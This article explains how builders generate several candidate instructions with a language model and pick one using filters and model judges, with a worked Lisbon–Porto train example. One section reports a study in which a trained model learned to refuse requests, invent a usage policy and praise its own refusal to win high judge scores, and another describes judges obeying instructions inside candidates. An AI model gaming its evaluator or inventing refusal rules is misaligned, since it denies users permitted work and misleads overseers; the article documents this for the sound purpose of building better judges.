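# Generating several instructions and letting a language model choose between them: how the selection works and how it is biased

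## Generating several instructions and keeping one

An instruction is a text that tells a language model what to do. It can be a single line ("Summarise this letter in two sentences") or several pages of rules for a customer-service assistant. People once wrote nearly all instructions by hand, but builders of training sets and tests now often have a language model write them. Because a single draft may not be good enough, many builders ask for several and have a model choose between them.

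The *generator* is the model that writes the instructions. A *candidate* is one of several instructions written for the same input, of which the builder keeps at most one. A *constraint* is a stated requirement that the instruction must meet, such as a length limit or a forbidden topic. The *judge* is the model that compares or scores the candidates, and it may also be the generator. *Best-of-n* means generating n candidates for one input and keeping the one that ranks highest. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, call it a popular way of getting better answers out of a model, and it works for any kind of text, including instructions.

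Generated instructions are best known as training data. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write about 52,000 instructions with matching inputs and responses, then trained GPT-3 on the result. Its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. Generated instructions can also be used as test items. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, built a training set of about 30,000 instructions, with an average of 13.4 constraints each, and a test with four levels of difficulty. A company can also have a model draft the standing prompt that its own assistant reads before every conversation. A flaw in that prompt does more harm than one flawed instruction among 30,000 training examples, which has little effect, because the prompt is used in every conversation.

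### Why one draft is often not enough

First drafts are already good by a loose standard. When one of the *Self-Instruct* researchers checked 200 generated instructions, 92% described a valid task. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) also checked 200 examples for *Unnatural Instructions* and found nine with an incomprehensible instruction. In both samples, most of the errors were in the inputs and responses attached to the instructions.

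Describing a valid task is fairly easy, though. Meeting several constraints in one text is harder, mostly because each added constraint is another chance to miss. Suppose a model meets any given constraint nine times in ten, and its misses are independent. Three constraints then all hold in 73% of drafts (0.9³), and eight hold in 43%.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested how well 15 models meet several constraints at once, using constraints that a program can check. The models wrote short texts such as essays, so the figures apply only roughly to writing instructions. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, had less than a 50% chance of meeting every constraint once there were seven. Twelve models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Many of the constraints were harder than anything a builder would normally want (sentences in alphabetical order,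 no letter "e" anywhere), and adding other constraints barely affected how well models followed a plain ban on one word. Unfamiliar requirements are a separate problem. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that most models of that time had overfitted to the few constraint types in popular benchmarks and did much worse on new ones.

More drafts help, but the gain is limited. If each draft succeeds with probability p, and the drafts fail independently, at least one of n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 30% and five drafts, that comes to 83%. Vasileva tried five drafts on three models, and the success rate rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected if the drafts failed independently. The five texts nearly always differed in wording, but they tended to fail in the same way. Her test also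 counted a success whenever any of the five passed the program's check, so a real judge, which sometimes picks the wrong draft, would do worse.

The obvious alternatives did no better. Telling the model to plan before writing had no effect. Having it check and revise its own draft added 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus.

Generating several drafts helps only if something can tell which ones are good, and builders rely on the idea that recognising a good text is easier than writing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, provide some of the clearest experimental support for this idea. They trained eight open models on invented facts and tracked how well the models could produce a fact when asked and confirm or reject it when shown. In every model family, the ability to verify facts appeared before the ability to produce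 them, and it also survived later training on unrelated material better.

Their evidence concerns recall of facts, however, and they separate that case from computational ones, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, and aesthetic ones, as when a reader recognises great prose without being able to write it. Judging an instruction hardly involves recall. It mostly involves computation, such as counting words, and taste, such as deciding whether the instruction sounds like a real person. The gap between verifying and producing also tends to shrink as a model is trained on more of the relevant data. The experiments therefore make the builder's assumption plausible but don't test it.

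### The procedure, step by step

For example, a builder testing a travel assistant might have a language model write realistic requests from travellers. The input for one request is a short description saying that someone wants to go from Lisbon to Porto by train, along with three constraints. The request must name a date so that the assistant can search. It must stay under 30 words because people type short messages. It must not mention price because the builder wants to see whether the assistant brings up fares on its own.

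The generator writes four candidates. A short program then applies cheap filters: it counts words, looks for a day and a month, and searches for "price", "cost" and the euro sign. One candidate runs to 36 words and another says "next Friday" where a date should be, so the program discards both. Two remain:

> Find me a morning train from Lisbon to Porto on 14 May, with a window seat and no more than one change.

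> Book me a train from Lisbon to Porto on 14 May, arriving before noon, in the cheapest class that has a table and a power socket.

The first has 22 words and the second has 27, and both name a date. The second breaks a constraint by mentioning price ("cheapest"), but the filter missed it because that word was not on its list. A person skimming the two could easily miss it too. The power-socket request is more specific and, if anything, sounds more like a real traveller.

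In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge is given the input, the constraints and both candidates, labelled A and B, and must say which candidate is better. It answers A, B or tie, usually with a rationale, a short explanation of the verdict. *SEAL* (2026), a method for comparing models' answers, has the judge vote separately on each requirement (left, right or tie) and reserves the tie for pairs with "no concrete, non-cosmetic difference". With the window-seat request as A, a careful judge would vote tie on date and length and A on price, citing the word "cheapest" in its rationale. A careless judge might choose B for its detail and wrongly say that neither request mentions money. The verdict can also depend on the order of the candidates, or on whether the judge wrote one of them.

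The main alternative is *pointwise scoring*, in which the judge scores each candidate without seeing the others. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of computer code, uses a scale from 1 to 5. On a scale that coarse, both train requests could easily get a 4, leaving the builder with no winner. Comparison has an advantage in a case like this because "cheapest" stands out more beside a request that has nothing like it.

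One comparison is enough to choose between two candidates, but with more candidates the builder has to combine the verdicts of several comparisons. *EvalAssist* (2025), a tool for running language-model judges, compares every pair against the user's criteria, attaches an explanation to each comparison and keeps the text with the highest share of wins. Four candidates need six comparisons this way, but only three in a knockout tournament like the one Guan and Du run.

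*RECAST* comes closest to a real example of the whole procedure. Guo and colleagues started from existing instructions and listed constraints for each. Four models (GPT-4o, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5-Pro) each rewrote the instruction to state those constraints in natural prose. The same four models then ranked the four versions, so each model judged its own text along with the others. The winner was chosen by Borda count, which gives a candidate points for its place in each ranking. The models ranked all the candidates together, whereas the travel example compares two at a time. Voting cost about $20 of the $175 spent on building the dataset, and rewriting cost $85.

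### Where the procedure came from

Generating several candidates and then choosing one is a much older technique than large language models. *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge* (Langkilde and Knight, 1998) describes Nitrogen, a system that turned a formal representation of meaning into English. Its grammar proposed many renderings of the same meaning, and a statistical ranker selected the most fluent using counts of word pairs in a large body of text. The grammar could therefore leave out some details of English, such as which plural is correct. It produced both "photos" and "photoes", and the ranker used the counts to choose between them.

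Heilman and Smith (2010), in *Good Question! Statistical Ranking for Question Generation*, used the same approach to produce questions for school reading exercises. Hand-written rules turned statements into far more questions than were needed, and a small trained model ranked them. Annotators accepted 27% of all the questions but 52% of those the model ranked in the top fifth.

Both of these rankers scored each text separately. Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022) argued in *PairReranker* that candidates from one model resemble each other so closely that separate scores can miss the differences between them. Their reranker read the source text and two candidates together and was trained to pick the better one. In their tests on news summaries, a model's default output scored 21.5 on a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, and the best of 60 outputs, identified using that human summary, scored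 33.8. Choosing from a smaller pool without the human summary, PairReranker raised the score only from 20.9 to 22.8.

*Self-Instruct* and *Unnatural Instructions* both came out in December 2022 and made model-written instructions a standard source of training data. *Self-Instruct* grew its collection from 175 human-written tasks, while *Unnatural Instructions* started from only 15 examples and produced about 240,000 instructions. Both projects filtered out bad or duplicate drafts and kept the rest, rather than choosing between candidates. *Unnatural Instructions* also had a model rephrase every instruction twice, but it kept the rephrasings as extra data, where a later project might have picked the best one.

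Methods that use a model to select followed within a year. *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath* (2023) describes a method that generates several candidate instructions for one passage of text and keeps the one that makes the passage most probable under a language model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, also wrote instructions to fit existing web texts, but had a model grade each pair of instruction and text pointwise. According to the survey *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning*, the model scored each pair out of five, and the researchers kept those with a 4 or 5.

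Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to use general-purpose models as judges with no special training. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, asked open models questions such as "Which Summary is more consistent, Summary A or Summary B?" and separately asked the same models for scores from 1 to 10. On a set of machine-written summaries, scores from the best pointwise scorer among their open models correlated with human ratings at only about 0.04 to 0.20, depending on the quality rated. In pairwise comparison, most models of that size or larger reached correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. Those models are tiny by present standards, and the researchers suspected that larger ones are better at scoring, so the size of the advantage is probably a poor guide to how a judge would perform in 2026.

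### Judging responses and judging instructions

Nearly all research on model judges concerns how they judge responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives the usual definition of the pairwise setting, in which the judge compares two candidate responses to the same instruction. The judge does not evaluate the instruction itself. Even some methods for selecting instructions work by judging responses. In *CodecLM* (2024), a strong model and a weaker one answer each generated instruction, and a judge scores both answers. If the scores differ widely, the method treats the instruction as useful for training the weaker model.

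How far results about judging responses apply to judging instructions depends on what the judge is looking for. Checking whether a text mentions price is the same task for both. Judging overall quality is different, because a response is good if it answers the question it was given, but the quality of an instruction depends on how useful another model's output is, and the judge usually doesn't see that output.

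There is little direct evidence, and the two best cases support different conclusions. In *RECAST*, human experts picked the same best instruction as the model judges 94.6% of the time, which is high agreement for a choice among four. But Guo and colleagues list only clarity and fluency as criteria for this check, although their description of the pipeline also includes completeness. The figure is therefore little evidence about whether the judges would notice a dropped or broken constraint, like the one in the power-socket request.

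*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge that chose among generated questions, which are closer to instructions than most responses are. Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight critical questions about a passage from a political debate, and Gemma 2 9B kept three. Random choice would have given 55.9% useful questions, and perfect selection 93.5%. The judge reached 59.3%, less than a tenth of the possible gain. The scoring may explain some of the shortfall, because it compared each generated question with a list of reference questions and could not rate about a quarter of the generated ones. Both models were also small. When GPT-4o replaced Gemma as the judge, the useful share on the competition's test set rose from 36.3% to 44.1% under the same automatic scoring, but on the validation set it stayed level, at 61.0% against 61.4%.

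## Producing the candidates and removing unusable ones

A judge can only choose among the candidates it gets. If all four travel requests mention price, the winner will too. Builders therefore need candidates that differ in ways that matter, and they need to remove the unusable ones before the judge compares any.

### Making a pool with real differences in it

The simplest method is to send the same prompt several times. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt soon diverge. Builders control how much the outputs vary with settings such as temperature, which makes unlikely words more or less likely, and top-p, which limits the draw to the most probable words whose probabilities add up to p. Higher values produce more variety but also more nonsense. *Harnessing the Power of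 David against Goliath* used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) generated 32 general instructions from each of 5,000 prompts and kept one per prompt, discarding 155,000 of the 160,000 instructions.

Changing the prompt between runs also adds variety. Most of these prompts contain a few example instructions, and different examples lead to different output. In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a small model write maths problems for its own training. They drew a quarter of the examples at random from 500 existing problems and the rest from problems the model had already written. Yu and colleagues showed the model two examples at a time, always from the same category, because pairing a storytelling request with a coding request can produce an unnatural hybrid.

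In *DS²-Instruct*, Xu, Samia and Liu (2026) varied their prompts more systematically. They started with 50 keywords for a subject, had a model expand the list over 100 rounds, and combined the keywords with six levels of thinking, from recalling a fact to creating something new. For finance exam questions, the resulting instructions contained 5,706 different verb-noun pairs. A version of *Self-Instruct* using the same generator produced 505 and repeated each about 29 times on average.

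That is variety across a whole dataset, where every prompt may ask for something different. Candidates for one input have to share its constraints, which leaves less room to vary the prompt. A builder could still ask for the Lisbon request once in the voice of a hurried commuter and once in that of a parent with luggage. Asking for several candidates in a single call also helps, because the model then writes the second with the first in its context. *CROP* (Li, He and Du, 2026) had a model rewrite maths problems with one condition changed, using a prompt that asked for up to three distinct candidates and told the model to prefer a different change in each.

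Finally, a builder can use several models to generate candidates, as Guo and colleagues did with four models in *RECAST*. Drafts from different companies' models probably have less in common than repeated drafts from one model. However, if one of the generators is also the judge, it may favor its own candidates.

A little arithmetic shows how much variety matters. Suppose the quality of candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the qualities of any two candidates for the same input have correlation ρ. A perfect judge choosing from four candidates then gains, on average,

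1.03 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

over a random choice. With unrelated candidates (ρ = 0), that is about one standard deviation. At ρ = 0.9 it is a third of one, and with exact copies it is zero.

The correlation here is in quality, and Vasileva's drafts showed that different wording doesn't guarantee different quality. Four travel requests that ask for the "cheapest", "most affordable", "best-value" and "budget" ticket all break the same constraint.

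### What a program can check

Before setting up any filter, it's worth separating the constraints a program can check from those that need judgement. In the travel request, a program can check the 30-word limit, but deciding whether the text sounds like a real traveller takes judgement. A program can only partly check the ban on mentioning price because, as "cheapest" showed, a word list can't catch every way of mentioning it.

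Anything a program can check exactly should never go to the judge. A program counts words correctly every time, uses almost no compute, and gives the same answer whichever candidate comes first. A judge can miscount, or count correctly and still prefer an overlong candidate, because an overall verdict lets other qualities outweigh a broken limit. Once the program has removed every candidate over 30 words, asking the judge about length can only add mistakes.

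Builders can often reword a requirement so that a program can check it. "Names a date" is easier for a program to check if the date must take the form "14 May". In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) wanted answers grounded in a source document, which sounds like a matter of judgement. They required at least 80% of each answer to be text copied from the document, which a program can measure.

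*SeRL* uses a typical set of filters based only on the text. One removes problems with fewer than 3 words or more than 150, since very short ones lack context and very long ones tend to repeat themselves or include the solution. Another removes problems containing words such as "image", "graph", "draw" or "plot", because the model can't see or produce pictures. Keyword filters are crude and also remove good problems, such as probability problems that use "draw" for taking cards from a deck. Losing a few good problems hardly matters when a model can write thousands more, but it matters more when an input has only four candidates.

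The third filter removes near-copies using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come in between. In the usual version, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Consider these three requests:

> Find me a morning train from Lisbon to Porto on 14 May.

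> Book me a train from Lisbon to Porto on 14 May.

> I need to get to Porto by rail on 14 May, starting in Lisbon.

The first has 12 words and the second has 11. They share the 10-word sequence "me a train from Lisbon to Porto on 14 May", so the score is 20/23, or 0.87. *SeRL* discards a new instruction if it scores above 0.7 against any existing one, a threshold that Fang and colleagues took from *Self-Instruct*, so it would discard the second request. The third request means the same as the second but shares only "to Porto on 14 May" with it, so it scores 10/25, or 0.40, and would be kept. ROUGE-L therefore removes instructions with copied wording but can leave many that mean the same thing.

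*SeRL*'s last filter selects problems by difficulty. The model answers each new problem several times, and a program finds the most common answer. The filter discards the problem if that answer makes up more than 80% of the responses, because the problem is too easy to teach the model anything, or less than 20%, because it is too hard or perhaps badly posed.

Fang and colleagues tested the filters by removing one at a time and training Llama 3.2 3B for the same number of steps each time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) and TabMWP (a much larger set of problems that involve tables).

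| Training data | MATH-500 | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 47.6 | 46.4 |
| All four filters | 52.6 | 70.6 |
| Without the length filter | 47.6 | 60.1 |
| Without the keyword filter | 48.0 | 62.5 |
| Without the similarity filter | 48.8 | 64.6 |
| Without the difficulty filter | 11.6 | 10.2 |

The three text filters look clearly worthwhile. Removing any one of them eliminated most or all of the gain on MATH-500 and lowered the TabMWP score by 6 to 10.5 points. Their ranking is less certain, because a difference of one point on MATH-500 is only five problems.

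*SeRL* has no answer key, so its training rewards a response for matching the majority. Without the difficulty filter, training collapsed because the model learned to end its solutions with the answer 0. Its responses then agreed with each other and earned the reward, while its accuracy fell. The filter is therefore essential for anyone who trains this way, but the result is weak evidence of its value for other uses, such as choosing test items.

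### Having a model score or repair the candidates

When a requirement needs judgement, a model can still check each candidate separately before any comparison. In an early example from safety research, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), language models wrote 154 test sets for traits such as a desire for power, and a model filtered what they wrote. Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

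That is a good result for individual items, but they may still make a poor test together. Hundreds of correctly labeled items can all repeat one idea in slightly different words. If the filtering model recognizes only a narrow range of statements as power-seeking, it will keep those and discard the unusual ones. A model's agreement with a statement about power also may not predict how it will act when it can gain power.

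*FineInstructions* applies a score threshold at a far larger scale. Patel and colleagues turned about 18 million real queries into templates and filled them in from web documents to make over a billion instruction-answer pairs. A small judge model (3.8 billion parameters) scores each pair from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (answers the query with nothing vague or superfluous), and the pipeline keeps pairs that score 4 or more. In practice, this also removes badly filled templates.

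To measure the effect of filtering, Patel and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered pairs and compared them on two collections of documents. They concluded that filtering helps overall, but the results are mixed. On the larger collection, the filtered model beat the unfiltered one in 61.4% of head-to-head comparisons of their responses. On the smaller one, it won only 46.5%, yet it did better than the unfiltered model against models trained by other methods. Filtering barely changed scores on a benchmark of mostly factual questions, which went from 30.1% to 31.7% on the smaller collection and from 33.3% to 33.0% on the larger.

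The effects were probably so small because the pairs were already decent. A threshold can only help by removing bad items, and a judge that also removes good ones reduces that benefit.

In *CROP*, each candidate is a pair of rewrites of a maths problem: a paraphrase with the same meaning and a version with exactly one condition changed. GPT-5.1 writes up to three candidates, and a separate call to GPT-5.1 acts as critic. A candidate passes if the critic accepts both rewrites, lists no violations, reports a confidence of at least 0.85 on each of three judgements, and finds that both problems have a definite answer of the same type. If none passes, the generator receives the critic's reasons and tries again.

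One rejected candidate had an error that a critic can catch but a program would miss. The original problem concerns the mean of nine numbers (9, 99, 999 and so on) and states that this mean has nine different digits. The rewrite changed only one word, replacing "mean" with "median". The median is 99,999, which doesn't have nine different digits, so the rest of the problem no longer makes sense.

Of the 16,755 problems that reached the generator, 16,148 had a passing candidate in the first round. The other 607 went to repair, and 446 of them (73%) then passed. Repair is worth having if a builder wants to keep as many inputs as possible, though here it added less than 3% to the dataset.

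These are acceptance rates and don't show how many of the accepted problems are correct. The critic is the same model as the generator, so the two calls probably miss some of the same errors. Feedback can let the generator satisfy the critic without fixing the underlying fault. Li and colleagues also had people inspect rewrites, and they warn that the critic's confidence values don't estimate how many items are correct. Some rejections were unrelated to quality. Of 143 complete candidates that still failed at the end, 20 had no usable verdict because the critic's call or output format had failed.

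### Judging an instruction by the responses it gets

All the filters so far except *SeRL*'s difficulty filter use the text of the instruction, sometimes with an answer attached. Running the instruction and checking the output is slower, but it addresses the problem that an instruction's quality depends on what another model produces from it.

**Perplexity of the intended output.** Sometimes the builder already has the output and needs an instruction to go with it. For an existing text O, the method in *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath* picks the candidate instruction I by the formula

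argmin over I of ppl(O | I),

the instruction that gives the text the lowest perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the words of the text probabilities p₁ to p_T, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T) to the power −1/T. A three-word text with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If a clearer instruction raises all three probabilities to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2.

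Selection improved scores by a fairly large margin. For 13,500 outputs from existing language tasks, a model trained on unfiltered instructions scored 40.3 on a benchmark of similar tasks, compared with 45.0 for one trained on the selected instructions and 44.0 for one trained on human-written instructions. For long passages from the web, selection raised the score on a long-form writing benchmark from 18.0 to 21.0. The choice of filtering model made little difference, as five versions of a 7-billion-parameter model gave scores between 20.9 and 21.1.

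However, an instruction that quotes the passage and asks for a copy would get an excellent perplexity under this formula, as would one that gives away most of the answer. A builder who uses this method should therefore limit how much of the output may appear in the instruction.

**The gap between a strong and a weak model.** *CodecLM* selects instructions by this gap. If S is a score from 1 to 10 for a response, the gap for instruction I is

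G(I) = S(strong model's response) − S(weak model's response).

The method keeps the instruction if the two models' scores differ by more than 3, whichever model scores higher. For example, it keeps an instruction on which the strong model scores 9 and the weak one 5. Otherwise, the instruction goes back to the strong model, which makes it harder and tries again, up to four times. Over 70% of the final data came from the first round, so many fairly simple instructions were already hard enough for the weak model.

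With this filter added to the rest of the method, the trained model beat or tied with the strong model in 79.8% of comparisons, up from 77.5%. That is a modest gain on one benchmark, and ties made up much of the total. The strong model also scored the responses, including its own. The researchers averaged the scores over both response orders to reduce position bias, but this doesn't address self-preference. A large gap shows only that an instruction is useful for this weak model, and the filter would reject the same instruction once the model had learned the skill.

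**Agreement among repeated answers.** *DS²-Instruct* has the generator answer each instruction N times and calculates

V = (number of responses giving the most common answer) / N.

The filter keeps an instruction if V is at least 3/5, with N set to 5. The idea is that a clear question leads to the same answer each time, while an ambiguous one leads to several. Xu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with and without this filter and found that the filter improved results on all four test sets they tried.

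*SeRL* uses the same measure with different limits, so the two methods treat many instructions differently. *SeRL* discards a problem as too easy if all five answers match and keeps it if only two match, while *DS²-Instruct* does the opposite in both cases. Both choices suit how the methods train. *DS²-Instruct* treats the most common answer as correct, so that answer must be reliable, whereas *SeRL* needs problems that the model sometimes gets wrong. A threshold copied from another project can therefore remove the instructions a builder wants.

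Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. The model that answered 0 to everything repeated the same wrong answer, although Xu and colleagues reason that a model is unlikely to do this.

Yu and colleagues tested a stricter version called Answer-Consistency. The generator works out a target answer while writing the question. A model then solves the question several times without seeing that answer or knowing how the question was built, and the filter keeps the question only if the majority answer matches the target. In their experiments, this worked better than requiring at least half of the responses to agree.

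**The worst response.** None of these agreement filters works for a request like the one about trains, because good responses to it can differ. For open-ended instructions, Yu and colleagues used the lowest score among K responses,

R(I) = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_K),

where each r comes from a reward model, a model trained to predict how much people would like a response. The lowest score is informative because a vague or contradictory instruction may still get a good response by luck, but it rarely gets K good ones in a row.

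For each prompt, they compared the 32 instructions drawn from it and kept the one with the highest R. This is best-of-n selection, but no judge reads the candidates side by side. They had first considered keeping every instruction above a fixed score, as earlier work had done, but scores are higher for some topics than for others, so a single threshold changed the mix of topics. Filtering further improved the trained models on both maths and open-ended tasks.

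All these filters measure whether an instruction gets a useful response, not whether it meets the builder's constraints. A good travel assistant would respond very well to the request for the "cheapest class that has a table and a power socket", so these filters would probably keep it even if it breaks a constraint. A person or a model still has to check each instruction against the list of constraints.

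### How large the pool has to be

Filtering removes candidates, so a builder has to plan for the loss. In the travel example, the program removed two of the four. If each candidate independently has a 50% chance of failing, all four fail for 6% of inputs and only one survives for another 25%. The judge therefore has nothing to compare for nearly a third of inputs. With eight candidates, that share drops to 3.5%.

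Real failures tend to occur together, so the true figures will be worse, especially for inputs with many constraints. If no candidate survives, the builder can generate more, send the reasons for failure back for repair, or drop the input. Dropping it takes the least computation, but leaves fewer of the most demanding inputs in the finished set. The order of the filters also affects how much computation is needed, since counting words before running a response-based filter avoids generating K responses for each candidate that is too long.

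## What the judge is asked: constraints and rationales

The two train requests that survived the filters now go to the judge, together with a prompt that sets out what to compare. A builder could write this one:

> Compare two requests that people might send to a travel assistant. Do not answer them or carry them out.  
> Situation: someone wants to go from Lisbon to Porto by train.  
> Requirement 1 (essential): the request does not mention price, directly or indirectly.  
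> Requirement 2 (preference): the request sounds like a message from a real traveller.  
> Request A: "Find me a morning train from Lisbon to Porto on 14 May, with a window seat and no more than one change."  
> Request B: "Book me a train from Lisbon to Porto on 14 May, arriving before noon, in the cheapest class that has a table and a power socket."  
> For each requirement, quote the relevant words from both requests, explain which request meets it better, and answer A, B or tie. Let requirement 2 decide only if requirement 1 is a tie. End with a line that contains only your overall verdict: A, B or tie.

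The judge isn't asked about the word limit or the date because a program has already checked both. It is still asked about the ban on price because "cheapest" got past the program's word list. Without the description of the situation, the judge would have no grounds for rejecting a well-written request for a bus to Seville.

The labels A and B give no hint of quality, unlike labels such as "first draft" and "improved version". Judges respond to such hints even when the texts stay the same.

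The closing lines rank the requirements, so the judge doesn't have to decide how much realism makes up for breaking a ban. Unclear priorities cause errors. In *IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark for judges, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) traced one drop in performance to judges that failed to identify whether a developer's standing prompt or the user's message took priority.

A fixed last line lets a program read the verdict, and the simpler the format, the better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) removes the required braces from the prompts for its smaller, self-hosted models because those models often left them out of their answers. A builder can also add a few solved comparisons for the judge to imitate, a strategy listed in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*.

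### When the judge obeys the candidates

A judge comparing instructions may follow one instead of evaluating it, because the judge is a model trained to follow instructions. Given "Find me a morning train", for example, it may start looking for trains. This risk is mostly absent when the judge compares responses.

That failure is easy to notice because the output contains no verdict. A judge that compares the requests as if it had to carry them out is harder to notice. It might prefer the window-seat request because finding a train is easier than booking one. That request is the better candidate, but not for that reason, and the same habit would pick the wrong candidate on another input. The judge may also follow instructions inside a long candidate. If the builder is comparing two standing prompts for an assistant, and one includes the rule "always reply in French", the judge may write its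 verdict in French.

A candidate can also sway a judge without giving it an order. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a judge's scores as the reward for training Llama 3.1 8B. The model learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add its own assessment that the refusal was appropriate. Judges gave these responses high scores. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The researchers had already added a rule and formatting safeguards to their own judge's prompt to prevent this kind of manipulation.

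Those were responses, and producing them took long training against a judge. A generator that writes four drafts and gets no feedback on which one won has no such incentive, but training it on the judge's choices would create one.

The prompt above takes three simple precautions. It marks where each candidate starts and ends, calls both candidates material, and puts the question after them. The Llama case is a reason not to expect too much from warnings alone.

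### "Which is better?" against "which meets the constraints?"

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* includes a typical general-purpose prompt. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail and ethicality, write a short explanation, and then rate both responses from 1 to 9.

With that prompt, the power-socket request would probably win, because it is more detailed and a little more creative, and none of the criteria concern price. Some of the other criteria barely apply, as it's hard to say what would make a request for a train "accurate". If the judge chose the power-socket request, the mistake would be in the question the builder asked, not in the judge's answer.

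Wen and colleagues compared the two kinds of question on responses to 842 instructions. In one, the judge received a single response and a checklist of constraints, and answered yes or no for each constraint. The response's score was the share of yes answers. In the other, the judge received the instruction and two responses, without a checklist, and chose the better one. The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how well the resulting rankings matched rankings built from human checks. Tau is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relation.

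All nine general-purpose models tested both ways had higher average scores with the checklist. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.572 with the checklist and 0.513 without it, GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 and 0.270, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.238 and 0.054. The checklist helped the strongest judges almost only when the constraints were scattered over a conversation or a standing prompt. On simple, one-message instructions, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly better without it, and GPT-5 mini did equally well either way.

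This suggests that a checklist helps mainly because the judge doesn't have to find the constraints itself. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two versions also differ in whether the judge sees one response or two. It probably also understates the danger for the train requests. Wen's judges were given the constraints in the instruction, whereas a judge given only two train requests and the question "which is better?" has no information about the ban on price.

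Even with a checklist, judges are better at confirming that a text meets a constraint than at catching a violation. Wen and colleagues scored each ability with F1, which combines the share of cases a judge finds with how often its reports are correct. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, scored 0.909 for satisfied constraints and 0.681 for violated ones, while people scored 0.923 and 0.744. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.801 and 0.151. About three quarters of the constraints in the test were satisfied, so a judge that always answers yes would be right about three quarters of the time without catching any violations.

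The type of constraint also matters. The judges did best on numbers and formats, which a program can often check anyway. They did worst on style and on fitting a social situation, and "sounds like a real traveller" involves both.

### One verdict per constraint, then a rule

Under the prompt above, the judge must give a separate verdict on each requirement. Choosing one winner from those verdicts then takes a rule, either applied by the builder or written into the prompt, and that rule can matter as much as the verdicts.

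Suppose the judge prefers the window-seat request on price, the only essential requirement, and the power-socket request on realism. If the builder adds a preference for useful detail and the power-socket request wins on that too, it wins by a simple majority of two criteria to one, even though it breaks the price requirement. If essential requirements come first and preferences only break ties, the window-seat request wins.

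Under a stricter rule, a candidate wins only if it is at least as good as the other on every constraint and better on at least one. Wen and colleagues built their reference rankings this way so that nobody had to weigh one constraint against another. But many pairs then have no winner, including the two train requests.

Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025), in *CIFE*, gave models 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each, and a judge marked each constraint as satisfied or not. Strong models satisfied over 90% of the constraints, but only 39% to 66% of their programs satisfied all of them, because each added constraint is another chance to miss. A builder who ranks candidates by the share of constraints they satisfy will therefore often keep one that violates a constraint.

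Labelling each constraint true or false may also be too coarse. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges that check one constraint at a time, adds a third label for partial satisfaction. This label fits a request for a train "next Friday" when the constraint asks for a date. The builder then has to decide whether partial satisfaction counts as a pass.

The builder can ask the judge for all its verdicts in one call or make a separate call for each constraint. Separate calls cost more, but they prevent a favorable verdict on one constraint, such as the power socket, from influencing the verdict on another, such as price.

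### A prompt that demands evidence

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) goes further and requires the judge to cite grounds for its judgement. A model writes three to five solutions to a coding, maths or science problem and then judges them. If none looks reliable, it repairs the top two, writes a new one from scratch, and chooses again.

The judge uses two kinds of criteria. Hard criteria, such as working code, are the same for every problem in a set. The model writes soft criteria for each problem before it has seen any solutions, so it can't tailor them to a particular solution. Soft criteria count only when the hard scores of two solutions differ by 0.01 or less.

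The judge first checks each solution separately, and answers "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown" for every criterion. The system reads off the probabilities that the judge gave to these three answers, q_S, q_V and q_U, and computes a weight

w = g × (1 − q_U) × (1 − H / log 3).

Here g is 1 if the judge cited valid evidence and 0 if it didn't. H is the entropy of the three probabilities, which is 0 when the judge is certain and log 3 when it finds all three answers equally likely. After one judgement, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score for the criterion is

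p = sigmoid(logit(π) + w × log(q_S / q_V)),

where π is a starting value such as 0.5. The logit function turns a probability into log-odds, and the sigmoid turns log-odds back into a probability.

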